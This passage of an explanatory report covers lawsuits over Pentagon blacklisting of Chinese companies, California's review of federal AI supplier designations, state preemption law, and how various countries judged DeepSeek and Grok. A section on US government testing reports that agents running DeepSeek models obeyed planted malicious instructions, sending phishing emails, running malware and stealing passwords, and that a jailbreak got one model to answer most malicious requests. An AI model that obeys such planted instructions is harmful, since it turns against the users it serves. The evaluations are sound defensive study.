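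Judges defer to officials who weigh evidence, but here the officials had misstated it, so the Pentagon's decision to list WuXi was likely arbitrary and capricious. Boasberg suspended the listing with a preliminary injunction. He did not decide whether a tiny shareholding or some laboratory work could justify a listing if the Pentagon described it correctly, and he stressed that he had not found WuXi free of security concerns. The Pentagon may list the company again if it describes the evidence accurately.

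WuXi had written to the Pentagon hours before the listing, offering to answer questions. It could probably have corrected the 5.32% mistake in a single letter if it had seen the report.

### Hesai and the right to answer first

The main issue for Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars measure distances, was whether companies are entitled to see such evidence in advance. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued in May. By August, government lawyers had concluded that they could not win, according to a Financial Times report cited in WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing "without prejudice" (Department of Defense, 2024) and immediately listed Hesai again on additional grounds. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the second listing in 2025.

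The D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed him on 18 August 2026, without deciding whether the Pentagon had enough evidence. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that constitutional due process required the Pentagon to tell Hesai what it intended to do, disclose the unclassified material it would rely on, and give the company a meaningful chance to respond before the listing became final. Section 1260H mentions none of these steps. But Hesai passed the stigma-plus test that Lin later applied to Anthropic, because a listing harms a company's reputation and bars it from some government contracts.

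The government objected that companies might use a warning to hide their ties to China, for instance by moving assets into new firms. Garcia wanted a specific reason to expect this of Hesai, which had already been on the list for months and so would have learned little more from a warning.

The ruling changed the law on notice only modestly. The D.C. Circuit had required the same steps for terrorist designations since 2001 and now extended them to Chinese military companies. It kept an exception for urgent cases, and a month later a different panel found that Anthropic's case was urgent.

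DJI had received no advance notice either, but it lost on this point four days before Hesai won. Its lawyers argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to maintain when DJI had, by one estimate, 90% of the world's consumer drone market. They did not properly develop the argument that succeeded for Hesai, that the listing automatically excluded the company from government contracts. Garcia wrote both opinions, and the results differed more because of what the lawyers argued than because of how the Pentagon had treated the two companies.

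### Secret evidence and deference

DJI won on a different point. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon had to show DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. Friedman upheld the finding without reading the secret text, using arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court held that he could not, because judges must assess the reasons officials actually relied on. It sent the case back to him, and he may now read the classified section and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

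Section 1260H has expressly allowed the Pentagon to show classified evidence to the judge alone since December 2024. This helps the government because a company can't correct a mistake it can't see. WuXi could expose the error about the fund because the sources were public. A judge reading a secret report alone might well miss a similar error. DJI's lawyer Derek Shaffer told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that it was "tough to be guessing at the government's rationale."

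Judges are also "extremely deferential" on national security, in the words of an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that Boasberg quoted. They have good reason to be, because officials usually know more than a judge about how China's armed forces obtain technology and may have intelligence that they cannot safely publish. But when deference is combined with secret evidence, a company has to show that officials were unreasonable without knowing exactly what they thought. Neither deference nor secret evidence helped the government much against Xiaomi or WuXi. It did not plan to rely on anything beyond the memorandum in Xiaomi's case, and it identified no classified intelligence in WuXi's.

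### What separated the wins from the losses

| Company | Main reason it won, wholly or partly | What happened to the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2021 | Narrow criteria and thin evidence | The Pentagon agreed to end it |
| Luokung, 2021 | Narrow criteria and thin evidence | It ended after a new executive order |
| WuXi AppTec, 2026 | Misread sources | The judge suspended it |
| DJI, 2026 | No public reason for one finding | It stayed in force |
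| Hesai, 2026 | No chance to respond beforehand | It stayed in force |

Companies got relief from the listing itself when they showed that the Pentagon's evidence did not support it. Hesai and DJI won because the Pentagon or the lower court had mishandled the decision, and the D.C. Circuit left both companies on the list while those errors were corrected. The court had little reason to remove Hesai's 2024 listing, since the Department of Defense (2026) had already published a new list in June that included both companies. However, five cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and a change of administration may have helped Xiaomi and Luokung.

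The wording of the criteria probably matters most over time, because Congress can change it after the government loses. The Pentagon can also strengthen a poor record or supply a missing notice and then reach the same decision, so Hesai's procedural victory helps Hesai less than Xiaomi's victory helped Xiaomi, although it may help more companies in future.

A company that wins in court shows that its blacklisting was unlawful or poorly supported, not that the company is safe. Even Xiaomi, which persuaded a judge that it did not meet the criteria, proved only that the Chinese state did not control it in the sense the law required. Nobody in the case examined whether its phones were secure. Similarly, the court in DJI's case accepted that the company received subsidies, but this did not establish that its drones spy on their owners. To find out whether a phone or a drone leaks data, an agency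 would have to test it.

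## Can a US state depart from the federal verdict?

A state government can generally buy from an AI developer that the federal government has blacklisted, and can refuse to buy from one that it accepts. California signed a statewide deal for Claude in June 2026, while the Pentagon's Section 4713 designation of Anthropic was in force. Texas, New York and Virginia took DeepSeek off government devices about a year and a half before the Department of Homeland Security signed its order against the company. The designations of Anthropic don't bind states, because the two statutes behind them cover purchases by federal agencies. Supreme Court decisions about state purchasing that interferes with federal law do limit states, as do the conditions attached to federal money.

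### California's review of federal designations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) on 30 March, less than four weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic. The order requires the state's chief information security officer to review any "new" federal supply chain designation. If the officer concludes that a designation is improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that this is a continuing duty with no deadline.

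The order does not define "improper". A designation might be improper because a court has found it unlawful, the evidence is thin, or officials meant it as a punishment. A security officer is well placed to judge a technical claim, such as Michael's warning that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but has no special skill in detecting retaliation and may not be allowed to see classified evidence. The order also sets no consequence if a designation is found proper. State agencies could keep buying from the company unless some other rule stopped them, so the review can only make buying easier.

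Anthropic's designation probably isn't "new", since it came before the order. Newsday described the review as applying the next time the federal government labels a business a supply chain risk. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), saw the provision as an apparent reaction to Anthropic's designation. Both accounts can be right, since one designation may well prompt a governor to write a rule for later ones. The officer could argue that Hegseth's refusal in June to reconsider was a new decision, but it only left the existing designation in place. The order also lets the officer review "other federal procurement changes", which might be a better way to reach Anthropic's case, though the officer would have no duty to act.

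The first designations that California had to review may have been those of DeepSeek and Acronis. Homeland Security signed its orders against them in July 2026, based on findings about supply chain risk. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* gives "supply chain risk" its narrower Section 3252 meaning, which would exclude these civilian orders. But Newsom's order cites no particular statute, so the broader reading, which would include them, is at least as good.

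### Certifications and a possible ban on some contractors

The order also gave state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil liberties, including unlawful surveillance. Because the departments only make recommendations to the governor, the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

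In an attestation, a supplier describes its own policies, and nobody has to test the model. Attestations could still change which suppliers look trustworthy. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans counted against it at the Pentagon but would presumably help it with California's government. A developer that had accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term might also qualify, though, because the certification concerns unlawful surveillance.

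By the same date, the state's Government Operations Agency had to recommend ways to avoid contracts with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". Requiring a court's finding protects suppliers from an official's unsupported suspicion. But a company that settled every privacy lawsuit would have no such finding against it, while one that fought a single case and lost might become ineligible. The agency could avoid this by recommending a minimum level of seriousness or a time limit.

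### What California has done since July

California does not appear to have published either set of recommendations, or any finding on a federal designation. The order didn't require publication, so the departments may have met the deadline in private. Newsom signed another AI order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), on 18 September. Its preamble mentions the March order but reports no results from it.

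The September order concerns independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks. California had just passed a law to certify them, and the Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. Newsom also asked for advice on placing these bodies inside large developers' laboratories to carry out audits. Audits would be much better evidence than attestations, but if California required them of every large developer, it would be acting as a regulator and could not defend the rule as a choice about its own purchases.

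The March order told officials to give state employees access to vetted AI tools. The only visible step so far that matches this came on 29 June, when the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) that agencies, cities and counties could get Claude at half price. The agreement's link to the March order is doubtful, although The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) called it the first major commercial agreement to come out of the March framework. The purchasing instructions in the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* cite an earlier order on government efficiency and don't mention the March one. A year before, the department's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) had already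 listed Claude among the products agencies could buy.

California therefore didn't need the review to buy Claude. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that the federal designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations, according to The Next Web. By his account, the state never considered the Pentagon's reasons. This matters little for most of the purchases, because the contracts are meant for low-risk office work, such as drafting and summarising, where Anthropic's two restrictions are irrelevant.

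The lack of a written assessment matters more in cybersecurity. State staff use Claude to scan and patch state software, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). California may well have reached the right answer there too, but a short assessment would have shown that the state had considered the risk of tampering.

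### States that ban what Washington has not

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January 2025, along with the Chinese-owned social media apps RedNote and Lemon8. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York followed on 10 February and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia a day later. They mainly worried that DeepSeek would send state data to China, and Hochul also mentioned censorship.

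Texas already had a list of prohibited technologies, which grew out of Abbott's 2022 ban on TikTok and also names products from Huawei and Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. With a standing list, a small agency doesn't have to investigate a foreign app itself, but it also can't easily make an exception for a harmless use, such as a university laboratory running DeepSeek's public weights on a computer with no internet connection.

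Some federal agencies blocked DeepSeek on their own networks at about the same time, but no general federal order covered it. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* cited the policy analyst Dean Ball's observation that the federal government had not designated any Chinese AI firm a supply chain risk. The federal government hadn't cleared DeepSeek either, so the three states did not contradict a federal finding. They decided sooner, which is easier for a governor who is only setting rules for the state's own phones.

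### When a buyer becomes a regulator

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. The Supreme Court has explained how preemption applies to a state's purchases in three decisions, all unanimous in their result.

In the 1993 *Boston Harbor* case, a Massachusetts agency required every contractor on a harbour clean-up project to accept a labour agreement with the building unions. A group of non-union contractors argued that only federal law could govern such matters. The Court sided with the agency, reasoning that a private owner could have insisted on the same agreement to get the work finished without strikes, and that a state acting as an owner could too.

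California's purchase of Claude fits this reasoning easily, since companies routinely buy discounted office software. Guidance under the March order would be slightly easier to challenge, because private companies don't issue findings about federal designations, but it would still concern only what California buys. The DeepSeek bans also fit, because an ordinary employer may decide which apps its staff can put on work phones.

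A state loses this protection if it tries to control what everyone else uses. In November 2023, a federal judge blocked Montana's attempt to ban TikTok throughout the state, partly because the ban intruded on foreign affairs. Less than two weeks later, another federal judge upheld Texas's ban on using TikTok on state devices and networks. Researchers had challenged that ban on free speech grounds because it covered professors at public universities.

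In *Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. It did so because the policy had little to do with getting good value for the state and was an extra punishment for conduct that Congress had left to a federal board.

A state can buy from Anthropic without punishing anyone. But if California refused to hire contractors because they had dropped Claude to comply with the Pentagon's exclusion, it would be penalising them for obeying federal law. A state ban on DeepSeek is safe under *Gould* when its purpose is to protect state data. A ban imposed because the company had broken federal export controls on chips would be much harder to defend, since it would add a state penalty to the federal one.

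California's possible ban on contractors that violate civil liberties looks most like Wisconsin's policy, which also relied on findings that courts had confirmed. That resemblance probably wouldn't invalidate the ban, because federal labour law leaves states unusually little room to act, whereas many federal privacy and civil rights laws let states add their own protections. The ban should be fairly secure if it is based on violations of California's privacy law, but not if it covers violations of federal labour law.

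*Crosby* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months after the state law passed, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them as Burma's conduct changed. Although Massachusetts and Congress wanted the same thing, the Court struck down the state law because it undermined this flexibility. The president could not offer Burma relief from pressure that Massachusetts controlled.

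The Justice Department would struggle to use *Crosby* against California. Anthropic is an American company, and Section 4713 protects federal systems without setting policy on what states should buy. Congress also let each federal agency head decide separately under that statute, which would weaken an argument that the country needs a single judgment on security risks.

State bans on Chinese products are closer to *Crosby* because they affect relations with a foreign power. The device bans probably survive, since they address a risk from the product itself, while Massachusetts was penalising outside companies to change how Burma was governed. A state law refusing contracts to any firm that does business in China would be much more likely to be struck down. The same might be true if a state kept a Chinese developer on its list after the president had agreed, as part of a trade deal, to accept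 the developer's products, although the state could still argue that it was only protecting its own computers.

### How Washington can still put pressure on a state

The federal government's strongest means of influencing states is grant money. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, relates them to the grant's purpose and doesn't coerce the states. It has already forbidden states to spend federal grant money on the Huawei and other Chinese equipment covered by Section 889. No such condition applies to companies designated under Section 3252 or Section 4713. Debarring Anthropic would affect states more than designating it, because debarred companies generally can't receive contracts worth $25,000 or more under federal grants.

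Morgan Lewis thought a preemption challenge to California's review was most likely if a contract involved federal funds. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and told other agencies to look for ways to use their grants similarly. The same order called for legislation to override many state AI laws while preserving states' rules on their own procurement and use of AI. But Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* warned companies that California's civil rights certification could still clash with federal policy, because the Trump administration treats some state anti-discrimination rules as compelled ideological bias.

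Shared systems give federal officials more direct control. State police use FBI databases and state tax offices receive federal tax records, and both must follow federal security rules to keep that access. A federal agency could amend those rules to keep a particular AI model away from its data. A state's National Guard answers to the governor for much of its work but uses Pentagon networks, and the Pentagon can exclude Claude from them regardless of California's judgment.

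Contractors may also stop using Claude in state work without any official asking them to, if they find it easier to drop it altogether than to exclude it only from their Pentagon work. A state list can likewise affect federal work, since a firm that wants work in Texas may drop a Chinese product everywhere.

### Buying Claude with state and federal money

California's Department of Health Care Services already uses Claude to help administer Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government jointly fund. Suppose the department buys 1,000 licences at $240 a year each, and staff spend 80% of their time using Claude on Medicaid work and the rest on programmes that only the state funds. The federal government normally pays half of a state's ordinary Medicaid administration costs, so the bill would be split as follows.

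| Work | Total cost | Federal share | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $192,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| State programmes | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| All licences | $240,000 | $96,000 | $144,000 |

The department first has to assess how risky the planned use is under the state's own rules. If staff will only draft and summarise documents, it can keep the assessment on file and place the order. If Claude will help decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the use would probably count as high-risk, and the department would have to consult the California Department of Technology and wait for its recommendations.

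The designation of Anthropic does not prevent the purchase. The buyer is a state agency, and using federal grant money for part of the cost does not make its order a federal procurement. States can mostly follow their own purchasing procedures when they spend grant money. The department should check that Anthropic is not debarred and that the terms of the department's federal funding contain no relevant restriction. Medicaid computer projects need advance federal approval if they are large or if the federal government pays more than the usual half, so federal officials could delay or refuse one that relied on Claude. An order for $240,000 of office software, with the federal government paying the usual half, would not normally need approval.

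If federal officials refused to pay their share anyway, the department could appeal, and the officials would have to identify a rule that the purchase had broken. A cautious department might avoid the dispute by paying for all the licences itself, which would cost it an extra $96,000 a year.

Congress could change this with a new grant condition. If it barred states from spending Medicaid money on designated suppliers, California could not spend the federal $96,000 on Claude, even if its security officer found the designation improper, but it could still buy Claude with its own funds. A harsher condition might cut off Medicaid money from any state that used Claude at all. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme, because the sums were so large that states had no real choice. California would have a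 strong case that the same reasoning protected its choice of office software.

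## Why do countries reach different verdicts on the same AI developer?

A foreign government is far freer than California to depart from Washington's judgment of an AI developer, because US federal law does not override that government's laws. It may also have concerns that American officials don't, such as dependence on the United States. Governments have disagreed about DeepSeek, Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Much of the disagreement arises because they were deciding different things, such as whether the public could download an app or whether a ministry could buy a model.

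### DeepSeek in seven countries

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days millions of people had downloaded its chatbot. Governments responded with very different measures.

| Country | Measure | Whom it affected | Outcome or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order restricting use of Italians' data, 30 January 2025 | The public | The app left Italian app stores, and a consumer body later reported that the service had returned |
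| Taiwan | Ban, 31 January 2025 | Agencies, public schools, state companies and critical infrastructure | Universities may use the model with approval |
| Australia | Ban, 4 February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Still on the official list in August 2026 |
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, 15 February 2025 | New users | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | Berlin regulator's notice to Apple and Google, 27 June 2025 | The public, if the companies had acted on it | The app was still available in August 2025 |
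| United States | Homeland Security exclusion order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Does not apply to national security systems |
| India | Plan to host the models on Indian servers, January 2025 | Researchers and companies | The finance ministry told its own staff to avoid AI chatbots |

Regulators find it hard to negotiate safeguards with a company that denies their authority, and DeepSeek made its own position in Italy worse by doing so. It told the data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and issued its order the same day (Garante privacy, 2025).

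Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, applied the same EU regulation, the GDPR. A company that sends personal data to a country the EU has not recognised as protecting it adequately must normally provide its own safeguards. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek was transferring its users' data to China unlawfully. Kamp's office had first contacted the company on 6 May, according to its German announcement, *Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte meldet KI-App DeepSeek in Deutschland bei Apple und Google* (2025). The office then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and, according to *German official urges Apple and Google to ban AI company DeepSeek* (Davies, 2025), asked them to remove it.

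The two app stores were free to reject the request. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not answered. The Garante had given DeepSeek an order, while Kamp's office had sent Apple and Google a notice. Italians lost the app and Germans kept it, although officials in both countries held much the same view of DeepSeek's legal position.

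South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further by negotiating. DeepSeek agreed to pause new downloads while it improved its privacy protections, and existing users could keep using the app (PBS News, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*). The commission's investigators found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. Their head, Nam Seok, objected more to the lack of consent than to where the data went. He said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission (Daum, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025).

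DeepSeek could fix that. The commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, a Chinese cloud company, and appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed four days after the commission announced its findings, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported.

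Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Home Affairs department, banned DeepSeek from government systems on the advice of the intelligence agencies, finding an "unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The South Australian Government issued a matching ban, citing DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". A new privacy policy would not have satisfied Australia, because DeepSeek cannot promise that Chinese officials will never demand its users' data. The federal ban was still in force in August 2026, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

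Taiwan's reasoning depended even more on where the product came from. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs cites possible leaks and cross-border data transfers, and classifies DeepSeek as a risk to national cybersecurity under rules from 2019. Taiwanese officials were already forbidden to enter confidential information into any generative AI tool, so the ban mainly protects against officials who ignore that rule. This extra protection is probably worth having in a country that China threatens with invasion. The premier, Cho Jung-tai, also raised concerns about copyright, censorship and biased training data. An opposition legislator, Lee Yen-hsiu, complained to the press that such a broad ban could hurt research and teaching.

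American officials reached a formal verdict much later. In April 2025 a House committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. The committee also found that Americans' data passed through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. The Department of Homeland Security signed its exclusion order 15 months after that report, long after several US states had banned the app from their own devices.

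Although India has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would keep users' data in India. The finance ministry's instruction to its staff that same week also covered ChatGPT, so it was more about confidential papers than about China.

A second Italian verdict on DeepSeek came from the competition authority, AGCM, and dealt with a different subject. AGCM was concerned that the company did not properly warn consumers about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. DeepSeek agreed to add permanent warnings in Italian and to invest in reducing the errors, and AGCM (2026) accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The company risked a fine of up to €10 million if it did not make the changes in time. Fang Liang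 of the consultancy Concordia AI said in The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) that the technical improvements would be harder to guarantee than the new warnings.

AGCM's demands make sense only if Italians can still use the chatbot. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* states that the service returned after DeepSeek made data protection commitments. If that is right, the Italian and Korean cases ended in much the same way.

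### The app and the downloaded model

Most of these measures were responses to the app. A user who runs downloaded weights instead avoids some of its risks but not others.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | Weights on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| The Chinese state orders a change to the model | It could take effect at once | It could affect only versions downloaded later |
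| Hidden or slanted behaviour from training | Possible | Possible |
| An outsider tricks the model into acting against its user | Possible | Possible |
| Users remove the model's safeguards | Difficult | Fairly easy |

Some governments have recognised this distinction. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said that universities permitted to use DeepSeek should download the model to computers holding no personal data (Taipei Times, 2025). Ko Hak-su, who chaired the South Korean commission while the app was suspended, thought the use of open-source models should be encouraged (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, 2025).

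Other officials have worded their bans broadly enough to cover both DeepSeek's own services and copies of its models run elsewhere. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* defines the banned products as anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which would probably include a copy of the weights obtained from an American cloud company. The US civilian order is similarly broad. A broad rule is easier to enforce, because an agency's IT staff can block a name without checking where each copy runs. But it also forbids uses that have little to do with the fear of data reaching China.

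Hosting the model locally does not reveal what DeepSeek trained it to do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source models, whose developers also publish the code and training data. Without the training data, a buyer has to judge the model mainly by testing its behaviour.

### What government testers found

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, published the most detailed official comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

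NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The security results matter more to a government buyer. In one set of tests, CAISI ran the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It planted malicious instructions to see whether the agents would abandon the user's task and follow them, an attack known as hijacking. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware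 and stole passwords. An agency that ran DeepSeek on its own servers would still face this risk, because it comes from the model rather than from where the data goes.

When the testers also used a common jailbreak on the same model, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That is alarming, but it matters less to an office summarising letters than to people a criminal might attack with the model's help. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That would be a serious flaw in a tool for writing history lessons, though not in one for finding software bugs.

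Readers have reason to be a little wary of how officials presented these results. CAISI evaluated foreign competitors for a department that promotes American industry, and Howard Lutnick, who heads that department, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong, and the difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be explained by a preference for American industry. The hijacking result is harder to interpret, since being 12 times as likely to obey an attacker could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

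Later tests were narrower. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks. V4 scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

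CAISI's finding on cost had reversed since 2025. V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%, although on one it cost 41% more. CAISI published no results on hijacking or jailbreaking this time. A government that wants to exclude V4 because DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack is therefore relying on tests of models that DeepSeek has replaced.

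Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. One exercise was a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

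The joint test gave British and American officials the same evidence about K3, which removes one common reason for disagreement. They could still draw different conclusions from it, because K3's hacking skill is weak evidence of whether a hospital could safely use it to draft letters.

### American companies that run Chinese models

The local use of Chinese open-weight models became a political issue in Washington in 2026. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a joint investigation into why American companies were adopting them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies adopted the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective.

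IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies the investigators studied. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

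The committees accepted that running the models in America substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, so their case rests on other dangers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal, and that companies could become dependent on them. It compared the situation with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

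The comparison holds only in part. A carrier has to send engineers to take equipment off its towers, while DoorDash told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately. It expected to need six months to replace the exception, a model built into a larger system. The chairmen have a stronger argument about tracing. A radio carries its maker's label, but a company can modify a model, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere did. The chairmen therefore want an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains. This would also help agencies obey the existing order against DeepSeek.

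The committee also described attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such attacks are a real danger of publishing the weights of capable models, but no purchasing ban would have prevented these, because the banks did not have to use DeepSeek themselves to be attacked with it.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building American open-weight models to compete with them. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation also examined whether American companies were having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. That question is partly about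 industrial policy, and a country with no AI industry to protect might see the same Airbnb servers as a way to save money.

The committee report is not law, so it doesn't bind anyone yet. If Congress adopted its recommendation on federal contracts, the United States would have a much wider rule than Taiwan's, which lets universities use the weights with approval.

### Grok: bought in Washington, blocked in Jakarta

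Governments disagreed about Grok largely over sexualised images rather than espionage. In the last days of 2025, people began using it on Musk's social network X to make these images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Indonesian officials said such images violated human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator complained that X relied too heavily on users to report abuse after it had happened.

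Both blocks were short. X restricted the editing of pictures of real people, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January after the company took further safety measures. Indonesia followed on 1 February but kept the right to block Grok again. Like the South Korean privacy officials, the two governments restricted access to their markets to get changes from a developer, then lifted the restrictions.

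European authorities opened formal inquiries instead of blocking the service. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating under the Online Safety Act whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating under the Digital Services Act whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue under the British law and 6% under the EU law. Opening an inquiry is not a finding against the company, and both inquiries concerned X's duties as a platform, not whether a government department should use Grok.

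On the day Ofcom opened its inquiry, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the AI models on the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon had already given xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That September, the General Services Administration arranged for civilian agencies to buy Grok for 42 cents per agency. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

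The governments that approved Grok and those that blocked it were judging different things. Indonesian officials were protecting people from sexual images that strangers made with a public service. Pentagon officials wanted a supplier that would accept their contract terms, and xAI was more willing to do so than Anthropic. An officer who uses Grok to summarise logistics reports does not create the risk that concerned Indonesian officials.

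The scandal was still relevant to a military buyer. A developer that releases an image tool without anticipating such an obvious abuse may have been careless with other safeguards too. The Pentagon could reasonably ask xAI what had gone wrong and test the version it was buying. The contract term could not address that concern, because it covers what the customer may do with the model, not how well the model works.

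### Anthropic's foreign customers

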